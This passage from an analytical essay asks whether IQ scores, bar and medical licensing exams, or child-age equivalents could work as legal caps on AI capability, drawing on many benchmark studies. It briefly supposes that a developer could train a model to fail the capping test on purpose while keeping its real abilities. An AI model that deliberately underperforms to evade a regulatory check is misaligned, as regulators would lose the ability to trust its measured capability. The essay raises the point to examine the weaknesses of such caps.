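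Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026). They wrote 39 algebra puzzles about balanced scales in words and made 39 with the same mathematical structure in pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 percent of the word puzzles and 69 percent of the picture puzzles. They interpret such differences as an architectural bias towards language, which larger models and more data may not remove. Their newest result counts against this: Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 percent of both sets. It is still relatively weak at noticing what is missing from a picture, scoring 80 percent, but the earliest Gemini model they tested scored 53 percent.

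Putting spoken questions into writing helps models on memory tests. A person hears a string of digits once and must remember it, while a model can look back at the digits as it answers. The 2024 Wechsler study acknowledged this advantage. It also kept some instructions that make no sense in writing, such as "Listen", and some models, instead of repeating the numbers, replied that they could not hear them.

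Time limits on human IQ tests don't carry over well to language models, because a model can write pages of reasoning in the time a person takes to read the question. The closest equivalent is a limit on how much reasoning the model may do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on a set of puzzle games. With the same test software, it scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum. A statute that copied the human time limit would let the developer choose how much reasoning the model does.

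The score also depends on how many times the model attempts each question and how the examiner combines the attempts. Suppose a model answers each Mensa question correctly in 60 percent of runs, with each run independent of the others. If the examiner averages seven runs, as TrackingAI did for o3, the model gets 21 of 35 right, which is an IQ of 109 at 3 points a question. If the examiner instead accepts an answer that at least four of the seven runs agree on, the model gets nearly 25 right, which is an IQ of about 121. Companies can build such voting into a product, or have several copies of a model check one another. PsyPost describes an experiment in which one program answered, a second criticised the answer and a third suggested a revision. The final score changed greatly with the make-up of the team. A regulator would have to decide whether to test the single model or the team.

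Leaving out subtests can have the largest effect. GPT-4o's verbal and memory indexes average 145.5, but adding its perceptual index lowers the average to 116. An examiner who dropped the picture tests because the model handled images badly would therefore raise the result by 29 points. That reason might be sound, since clinicians also avoid visual tests with blind people. But clinicians do so to avoid understating a person's reasoning, and they don't use the result to decide whether the person is too capable.

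### What an IQ of 200 could mean

Norm groups are far too small to support scores at the top of the IQ scale. The fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale had a norm group of 2,200 people. About 1 person in 31,600 reaches an IQ of 160, so the expected number in that group was about 0.07. The publisher would have to test nearly a million people to expect 30 who reach 160.

By 2024, language models had reached the top of some Wechsler tests. Four of the ten models in the 2024 study scored 150 on working memory, the maximum for that index. All ten repeated nine digits in order, the longest sequence in the subtest, which 17.5 percent of people in their late twenties can also do. For the 2026 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote strings of up to 1,600 items, and Gemini 3.0 Flash answered every question correctly on all four memory tests. They used an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the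 reference point for their new scale and expect to need harder questions and a new reference model soon.

A scale of this kind can extend well above the best people, but it no longer includes a human reference level. It can also run short of questions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) scores systems relative to a language model and is meant to measure systems stronger than that model. It could measure only a limited range above the model, with few questions covering that range, though the range may be wide enough for much stronger models.

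Suppose a legislature banned AI systems with an IQ above 200. If the number expresses rarity, it is 6.67 standard deviations above average, a level reached by about 1 person in 76 billion. Just over 8 billion people are alive, and on a perfect normal curve the most able of them would have an IQ of about 195. Nobody could norm a test at 200, because there are no people at that level to test. A prosecutor could show that a system had outperformed everyone alive, but could not show that its IQ was above 200.

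Extending a straight line past the data to get the number also gives an absurd result. At 3 points a question, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 on the Mensa test already corresponds to a nearly perfect paper, and a score of 200 would require 51 correct answers on a 35-question test. Under the old mental-age formula, 200 describes a six-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old, which is presumably not the level of capability the legislature wants to ban.

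Some high IQ figures for AI are based on how few people have matched an achievement. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* estimates that about 1 American in 8 million gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and converts this to a "Math-IQ" of 177. AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026. However, the rarity of a perfect score also depends on how many teenagers train for the contest, and the United States sends only six a year. The method also covers only one subject and cannot rate performance that no person has matched.

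### Skill and the ability to learn

Better norms and harder questions would not answer an objection from the computer scientist François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a score on a known kind of test measures skill, and that skill is a poor guide to intelligence in machines. A developer who knows the task in advance can give a system skill at it by programming a solution or training on enough examples. Chess programs, for example, beat the world champion but could do nothing else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

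If intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, as Chollet defines it, IQ tests measure it tolerably well in people. Most people have spent little time on matrix puzzles, so someone who solves hard ones probably learns other things quickly too. That inference fails for a model whose developer has generated millions of practice puzzles. Suppose two systems each solve 30 of the 35 Mensa puzzles, one after training on 200 similar puzzles and the other after training on 20 million. They have the same IQ, so an IQ cap would treat them identically, even though the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition and more likely to pick up a dangerous skill that nobody tested.

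Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability to learn. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so players have to discover both the controls and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, the median number of actions among the players who completed it became the human baseline. A model's score reflects how few actions it needs as well as whether it finishes. ARC Prize lists these results:

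| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for Chollet's argument. It scored 136 on TrackingAI's offline test, higher than about 99 percent of people, but in the same month it scored less than 8 percent on games that ordinary people can solve. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43 percent on those games, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. An IQ cap would have classed GPT-5.6 as exceptionally able even though it was still very poor at learning something unfamiliar.

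That weakness lasted less than two more months. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Part of the jump came from the test software. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was the 62.7 percent mentioned above. When the software also preserved its private reasoning between moves, the model scored 99.9 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the higher figure, as any company would for publicity, but under a legal cap the company would argue that the standard set-up was the fair one.

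ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, and suspects that the model will have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Even so, ARC-AGI-3 would make a better cap than an IQ test in one respect. A law could forbid any system that learns new games in fewer actions than the median player, and there are enough people near the median to measure that limit properly. But leading models have beaten the median player since September, so a legislature that adopted the limit now would have to order them off the market. GPT-6.2 also scores 100 percent, so the test can't distinguish it from anything more capable.

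### Whether IQ still ranks models correctly

One reply to Chollet is that, whatever matrix puzzles measure, an IQ could still serve as a rough indicator of general ability if models that do better on the puzzles also do better at most other things, much as a child's height roughly indicates age.

The evidence partly supports this. In the Wechsler study, smaller and older models consistently did worse. OpenAI models' offline scores also rise in order of release, from 64 for GPT-4o to 116 for o3 and 136 for GPT-5.6. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 models text versions of 13 tasks from experimental psychology and found that the scores shared two dimensions, the first closely tied to model size. Whether models have a single general factor like the one psychologists find in people is a separate dispute.

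IQ scores are too coarse for a law that has to distinguish one year's models from the next. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one capability index, whose numbers look similar to IQ scores but are unrelated to them. The leading score on the index rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 a year later, with eight models setting new records in that time. Over roughly the same period, no model scored above 130 on TrackingAI's offline IQ test. An official who watched only the IQ scores would have missed much of the year's progress.

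The correlation also comes from models whose developers were not trying to stay under a cap. A company trying to stay under one could train its model to fail matrix puzzles without reducing its programming ability or knowledge of biology, so a low IQ score would not show that the model was weak.

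## Professional and academic exams as a limit

Licensing exams avoid some of the problems of IQ tests. They have an official pass mark, and their questions concern paid work. Tens of thousands of people take the American bar exam, the test for new lawyers, every year, so a legislature could forbid any AI system that scores above, say, the 90th percentile of candidates. But a long dispute over one model's 2023 bar exam result shows how much that rule would leave undecided.

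### GPT-4's four percentiles on the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use, is scored out of 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from eight written tasks. The most common pass mark is 270. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 298 for GPT-4, at about the 90th percentile, and 213 for its predecessor GPT-3.5, at about the 10th. Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who ran the simulated exam, reported 297, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

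The body that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's 90th percentile figure matches a chart of results from Illinois in February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates.

Martínez then compared GPT-4 with three other groups. For July test-takers, he used another chart published by Illinois. For first-time takers, he assumed a normal curve with an average of 287.6 and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 31 percent score below the passing score of 270 and 62 percent score below GPT-4's 298. The share of passing first-time takers who score below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45 percent.

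| Norm group | GPT-4 overall | Multiple choice | Written tasks | Score needed for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th | 300 |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th | 320 |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | about 334 |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 340 |

If a statute banned systems above the 65th percentile on the bar exam, the same answers would make GPT-4 illegal if officials compared it with February or July candidates, but legal if they compared it with first-time takers or people who passed. A limit at the 90th percentile would set the maximum score at 300 or 340 points, depending on the comparison group.

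VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez has the better argument about the February figure, since people who have recently failed are an odd standard for human ability. But none of the other three groups is obviously the right comparison. "Better than most lawyers" suggests a comparison with people who passed. Martínez notes, however, that candidates gain nothing professionally by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile in that group means less than it would on an admissions test.

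The norm group also changes from year to year. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that the average on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. Near the middle of Martínez's curve, one point corresponds to about two percentiles, so a model that gave the same answers in both years would have risen by almost four percentiles. In Taiwan, the pass mark depends partly on the other candidates. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) explains that a candidate there must reach a minimum score and finish in the top 33 percent, and reports that five models met the threshold.

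GPT-4's score of 298 is also less certain than it looks. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got 75.6 percent accuracy, against the original 75.7. The essay score is more doubtful, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking guide or bar-exam training, and they compared the essays with sample answers that had no published marks. If the true essay score was 9 points lower, it would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 24th.

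The prompt also affects the score. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9 percent right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5 percent, which moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of people who passed. A cap would therefore have to specify the prompt.

### Current models on law, medicine and other licensing exams

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 14 models 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam (*From Small to Large*, 2026). The best two scored 94.7 percent, while human experts score 87 percent and the pass mark is 60 percent. The weakest, a small model from July 2024, scored 67.5 percent. A cap at the pass mark would therefore ban all 14, including models that a hospital can run on its own computers. A cap at expert level would ban the leading models if the statute used the US exam. It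 would not ban them if the statute used the Indian medical entrance exams, on which the best model scored 83.8 percent and experts score 90 percent.

Results elsewhere are similar on multiple-choice exams. All five commercial models tested in *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) met the pass criteria of the Korean medical licensing exam on the questions available. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) calculated that three fairly small open models would have ranked among roughly the first 600 to 3,000 candidates in the national exam through which doctors in Spain compete for specialist training. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the best human candidates on all four objective Indian law exams in the study.

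Written law exams are harder for most models. *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on 81 cases in German public law, using a scale on which the official solution scores 100. Claude Opus 5 scored 76 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67, but the median was only 30. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that law professors at the University of Maryland graded GPT-5.5's final exams on the same curve as their students'. Its grades ranged from B+ to A+, no clear improvement on those of an older OpenAI model, o3, a year earlier. However, the comparison covers only a handful of exams, and a model that already gets an A+ cannot get a higher grade.

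Essay exams also raise the earlier problem of who does the marking. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners marked Thai bar essays by students and language models without knowing that any models had taken part. The eight models averaged 13.1 out of 30, below the pass mark of 15. Two of them passed, as did 15 of the 42 students. There were only three questions, and the examiners disagreed sharply about one. When an answer reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive statute, two examiners gave it 6 to 8 marks out of 10 and the third gave it 1 or 2. That difference could decide whether a system was legal. Automated marking would hide this disagreement without resolving it, since none of the 26 language models used as markers was consistently as severe as the strict examiner.

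A model's score also depends on how much a profession publishes. On the US licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators, an open model of moderate size started at only 52 percent. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) attributes this partly to training data, since medical and legal texts are widely available online while reactor manuals are scarce. Under a cap on exam scores, a developer could lower a model's score on a law exam by leaving law textbooks out of the training data, and a customer could then supply them.

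### How researchers detect contamination

A developer whose model scored above the limit could argue that the model had already seen the questions. Public IQ tests raise the same doubt more than offline ones do. Researchers can check whether a model has seen the questions in several ways.

The simplest check for exam questions in the training data is to search for their text. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three strings of 50 characters at random, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the data. This flagged none of the bar exam but 39 percent of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Without the flagged questions, GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169, or from about the 88th percentile to the 97th. If memorised answers had been inflating the score, removing those questions should have lowered it. But the search misses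 questions that differ slightly in wording, and it produces false positives because it does not check whether the answer was also in the data.

Another method is to use questions written after a model's training data ends. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model with training data up to July 2024, tested on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. The model solved 58.5 percent of the problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 11 of the 30 problems from 2025 (36.7 percent).

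Memorisation probably explains little of that 22-point drop. The model finished its reasoning on 62 percent of the old problems and on only 11 of the 30 new ones, and it got all 11 right. The clearest sign of memorisation is that it correctly answered 6.6 percent of the old problems on which it never finished reasoning, which contributed about 2.5 of its 58.5 points on the old set. But familiarity might also have helped it finish the old problems, and 30 new problems are too few to rule that out.

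As with the offline IQ questions, the new problems may simply be harder, so people should answer them too. In the Thai study, the examiners wrote new questions, and students took the same exam as the models.

An examiner can also reword a question or change its numbers. If a published problem asks for a year's interest on $800 at 5 percent, the examiner can change the sum to $950. A model that still answers $40 is recalling the published answer. A large drop in score across the whole exam suggests memorisation, but an unchanged score does not rule it out, because a model that has practised a question in several wordings will probably cope with one more. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports widespread reworded copies of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to remove duplicates. When the researchers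 deliberately trained models on such copies, accuracy on a reasoning test called MuSR rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat. They recommend reporting results on a control test from the same field, because a gain only on the exam suggests that the model has learned the exam rather than the subject.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options to exam questions and asked it to write the missing questions. The best model reproduced the substance of 27 percent of them. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. Even if memory caused that whole difference, removing it would lower a leading model's score by only about 2 points. The effect could be larger, because a model may have seen questions that it cannot reconstruct, but this estimate still makes contamination an unlikely explanation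 for scores above 90 percent.

Under a cap, these checks would mostly serve the developer, who would want to prove contamination and is usually the only one able to search the training data. The developer would also have less reason to keep exam questions out of that data.

### How fast an exam stops separating systems

In January 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines, in a paper of the same name. The best model at the time scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent. Fable had access to tools, which may account for part of the gain.

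If Congress had responded to the January 2025 paper by banning any system that scored above 50 percent, the limit would have been six times the best score at the time and would have seemed far off. Less than two years later, it would have outlawed a product on general sale. A score of 50 percent would not have marked a human level either, because the exam covers so many specialties that no single person could be expected to do well. As with an IQ test, a statute would also have to name the edition, since the exam's makers have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions.

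Older exams also no longer separate the best models. On the US medical licensing questions, the best score rose from 60.2 percent in 2022 to 86.5 percent in 2023 and 94.7 percent in 2026. The top four models are now within a point of one another, which is less than the margin of error. Across the four medical tests that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, all 12 of their main models answered the same 47 percent of the questions correctly.

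A legislature that wanted to allow today's medical models and forbid much stronger ones would have to set its limit between the leading score of 94.7 percent and 100 percent. The 95 percent interval around the leading score runs from 93.3 to 95.8. Much of the remaining 5.3 percent may be ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key, which a stronger model would not necessarily get "right".

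A fixed cap can also fail by never taking effect. On PubMedQA, which asks whether the abstract of a medical study supports its research question, GPT-4 scored 81.2 percent in 2023 and the best model of 2026 scored 81.6. A cap of 85 percent would have allowed both models, even though AI improved in other areas over those three years.

Scores can also rise too suddenly to give any warning. Martínez estimates that GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time bar candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd, so OpenAI's models crossed both the pass mark and the human average in a single generation. A regulator with the power to update the threshold could move to a harder exam, but would have to do so before the next generation arrived.

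### Exam scores and real work

A licensing exam works for people because the knowledge it tests usually comes with other skills. Examiners can ask only a few hundred questions, but a law graduate who answers most of them has normally spent years reading cases, drafting documents and having teachers correct the mistakes. The exam doesn't check whether the graduate would notice that a client had left something out, or could manage a case for six months. Most people who pass can learn to do these things.

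A model can acquire the knowledge an exam tests without the other skills the profession requires. Martínez points out that the bar exam is closed-book for people but effectively open-book for a model trained on a vast library. He also doubts that the exam measures lawyers' ability well, since it tests general law rather than the law of any one state, and lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work.

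Medical exams provide some direct evidence. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and asked the same questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Doctors would presumably also do worse without the options, and without a human comparison it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to models. The Spanish results are stronger evidence. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared the models' reasons with physicians' explanations and found that in 13 to 38 percent of correct answers, the model had rejected a wrong option for a medically unsound reason. Two of the models could read images, but they were just as accurate when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with one from another question. These two models scored high enough to qualify for a specialist training post, but their scores don't show that either can interpret a scan. The study tested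 small models from 2025, and larger ones may reason better.

Employers usually need a whole job done correctly, and high scores on separate points can also hide how rarely that happens. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 88.0 percent on business questions under standard marking and 50.9 percent under marking for complete answers. Occasional errors on individual points can produce a gap of this size. If a good answer has to cover five points and a model has an independent 88 percent chance of getting each one right, it gets all five right only 53 percent of the time.

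*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closer to actual employment. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In the same month, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the top human candidates in Indian law exams. The index covers many kinds of freelance work rather than legal practice, so the two results don't compare an exam with the job it licenses. But anyone judging by the exam scores alone would have badly overestimated what AI could do for an employer.

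That gap has since narrowed. In Anthropic's November 2026 release, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the index, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Supporters of an exam-based cap could reasonably argue that exams give early warning, since models passed them before they could do the work. Early warning is useful for a trigger, but a cap at the bar exam's pass mark would have banned GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before the best agent could complete even 3 percent of the freelance projects. Exam results also don't show how soon models will be able to do the work. The best score on the index was 2.5 percent two and a half years after GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and then rose by almost 39 points in 13 months.

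## Age-equivalent measures, from child development to dementia screening

A cap based on exams for lawyers and doctors would be at the level of trained adults. A more cautious legislature could rule that no AI system may be "more able than a child of seven". Everyone has some idea of what a seven-year-old can do, and publishers can easily find enough seven-year-olds to norm a test on, which they can't do for people with an IQ of 160.

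The word "able" is ambiguous. If it means that a system may not beat the average seven-year-old at any task, the rule bans pocket calculators. Requiring the system to do worse on only one task would permit nearly every system on sale, since a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as tying a shoelace. The drafters would presumably mean overall ability, so they would need a single age that describes the whole system.

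### Mental age

In 1908, Binet and Simon revised their intelligence test for children and grouped its tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who could do the tasks up to the seven-year-old group had a mental age of seven. A few years later, the German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age, and this ratio became the original IQ.

The ratio of mental age to actual age doesn't work for adults because their average scores stop rising as they get older. If average scores level off at 16, an average 16-year-old has an IQ of 16/16 × 100 = 100, but the same person performing just as well at 32 has an IQ of 50. Psychologists therefore began comparing adults with others of their own age. Also, if the average 30-year-old does no better than the average 16-year-old, no score corresponds to a mental age of 30, so a legal limit stated as a mental age has to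 be a child's or a teenager's.

### False-belief tests

The best-known attempt to give a language model an age used tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. In one test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what Sam, who hasn't looked inside, believes is in it. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The child has to say where John will look for it. Three-year-olds find these questions hard, while most six-year-olds get them right.

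Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such tasks to several language models. A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70 percent, about as many as six-year-olds. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90 percent, about as many as seven-year-olds.

Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to the popcorn and cat stories, each of which made the original answer wrong. Ullman then measured the probability that GPT-3.5 would still complete a sentence about the character's belief with that answer.

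| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
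| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The wording of the question also mattered. When the transparent-bag story ended with Sam delighted with what she had found and the words "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 percent to 36.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table, and nobody should say that it is 99 percent of the way to multiplying. An age equivalent cannot give such failures extra weight, because it is derived from the total score.

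In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) responded to critics by rewriting the stories and adding controls. Each task now had one story with a false belief and three near-copies in which the belief was true, for example because Sam had opened the bag. Four more stories were the same except that the popcorn and chocolate were swapped. To get credit for a task, a model had to correctly answer two questions about each of the eight stories, 16 in all.

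| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (January 2022) | 70%, level with six-year-olds | 5%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 90%, level with seven-year-olds | 20%, below three-year-olds |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 95% | 75%, level with six-year-olds |

GPT-3.5's age-equivalent score fell from seven years on the original tasks to under three on the revised ones, although nobody had changed the model. A legal cap at age six would have banned the model based on the first score and allowed it based on the second.

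The revised ages are also doubtful. They come from comparing the models with children's averages across 178 earlier studies, but Kosinski acknowledges that the new scoring is stricter than most researchers use with people. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of getting each question right would get all 16 right only 0.9¹⁶ = 19 percent of the time, and so would rank below three-year-olds. Real errors tend to cluster, so this exaggerates the effect, but six-year-olds would surely lose marks on sets of 16 questions too. Until someone gives children the same sets, it is unclear what age GPT-4's 75 percent represents.

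Kosinski also objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to show how common such failures are. GPT-3.5 may not have understood what "transparent" implies, just as poor children once failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested this kind of explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by altering the transparent-container story a little at a time. They found that models often fail because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

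That supports Kosinski on the transparent bag, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 got Mark wrong, since Mark had moved the cat himself. Even the charitable explanation weakens the case for an age limit, because a child who passes the standard test at seven also knows that people can see through clear plastic, so children's tests don't have to check for this.

Later comparisons gave models higher age equivalents. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023) compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on harder material, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) recounts that models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children. Another review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding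 irony. GPT-4 has therefore performed at the level of six-year-olds in one study and of people in general in another.

Ullman expected later models to pass both the classic tasks and his variations, but argued that this would not settle the question, because a test can work well for children, who learn from far less language than a model does, and still be poor evidence about a machine. A legislature that cared only about behaviour could ignore that argument, but would still have to choose between Kosinski's two scoring methods.

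### Ranking search engines against three people

False-belief tasks cover only one ability. *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) describes a test meant to place whole AI systems on the same scale as people aged 6, 12 and 18. Its 15 parts cover taking in, storing and producing information, and creating something new. In one part, the examiner asks aloud, "What is nine plus twelve?" In others, the test-taker has to name the longest river in the world, draw a rectangle, or make up a short story from given words.

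The 18-year-old scored 97 out of 100, the 12-year-old 84.5 and the six-year-old 55.5. Google's search engine scored 26.5 in 2014 and its 2016 system 47.3, still below the six-year-old. Apple's Siri scored 23.9. A cap at age seven would have to fall between 55.5 and 84.5, or at about 60 if scores rise steadily from six to twelve. But the earlier paper *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015) mentions only three human subjects, so the score for each age comes from one person. Another six-year-old might have scored 45, which is lower than the score of Google's 2016 system.

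A search engine's low total also had a different cause from a child's. *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (2015) reports that the Korean search engine Naver got full marks on three of the test's 15 parts and zero on ten. Naver had no means of attempting most of the parts on which it didn't get full marks, whereas a six-year-old does many things somewhat badly. Its owner could have raised the total by connecting existing software for speech or drawing.

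Liu and colleagues also sorted systems into seven grades by what they can do, such as storing new information or sharing it over a network. They put AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's best Go players four games to one, in the third grade with home computers and mobile phones.

### Chatbots and the dementia screen

In 2024, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short test that doctors use to screen for dementia. They reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that older versions scored lower. According to *DiAbot*, a paper about a chatbot that screens people for dementia, several models scored below the standard cut-off and did poorly on visuospatial tasks.

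The older chatbot versions scored lower because they were less capable from the start, not because they had declined with age. Decline is a fall from a level that the same individual once reached. A model's weights stay fixed after training unless its developer changes them, so a 2023 version would score about the same today under the same conditions as it did when new. To show decline, researchers would have to test one unchanged model repeatedly and find its scores falling.

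The cut-off is also meant for people who, as healthy adults, could do everything on the test. A doctor has reason to worry when a retired teacher can no longer copy a simple drawing, but the same failure isn't a sign of decline in a model that never learned to draw.

Even in people, a score below the cut-off may reflect the norm group more than any cognitive impairment. In *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, only 52.5 percent of cognitively intact ethnic-minority participants in Britain reached the MoCA threshold for normal cognition, while 96.5 and 98 percent of the same people passed two other screens. Pass rates were lower among those with less schooling or weaker English. A cut-off that misclassifies nearly half of a group of healthy people is not much use for assessing software.

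A legal cap based on a dementia screen would be very low, because the highest level it could forbid is normal adult performance on easy questions. The questions are easy because doctors want to separate impaired adults from healthy ones, so an average adult can score nearly as high as a brilliant one.

### Picture puzzles for young children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the visual weakness found in the dementia study on a much larger scale. It has 388 picture questions of 22 kinds, based on textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12. The test-taker follows a line through a tangle, finds the odd shape out, or counts blocks in a stack where some are hidden. The questions need little language and almost no knowledge.

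Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 percent. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. On counting blocks, the adults made no mistakes and no model scored above 20.5 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the errors to models turning the picture into words and losing the exact shapes. A person can follow a line with a finger, but a model that describes the line's route in words is liable to switch to another line at a crossing.

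To get age equivalents, the researchers gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored lower than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds, or about four of the 20 questions. All the children came from a single school population, so the ages are approximate.

These scores went out of date within six months. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), a Chinese AI developer, published new BabyVision results alongside its K3 model:

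| Test-taker | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% |

The July models could write and run Python code, for example to enlarge part of a picture, which may account for some of the gain. On ZeroBench, another set of visual questions, Kimi reports that using Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23 to 46 percent. The children had no such help, so a regulator would have to decide whether a model using code is taking the same test as the children.

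Nobody can convert the July scores into ages, because the children answered only 20 of the 388 questions. But Claude Fable 5 scored within four points of the adults. A cap at the six-year-old level on this test would have allowed every model in the January study and probably banned the leading ones by summer. The score rose by 67 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, though part of that gain may be due to Python. Children take years to improve that much, and they improve at many other things in the meantime.

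### Why one age does not fit a machine

Children's abilities develop together. Someone who knows that a typically developing child is seven can guess that the child can speak in full sentences, do simple sums, follow a line through a maze and understand that other people can be mistaken. The age is useful because it predicts all of these abilities at once. An examiner can estimate it from a few test questions, then use the estimate to predict many abilities the questions didn't test.

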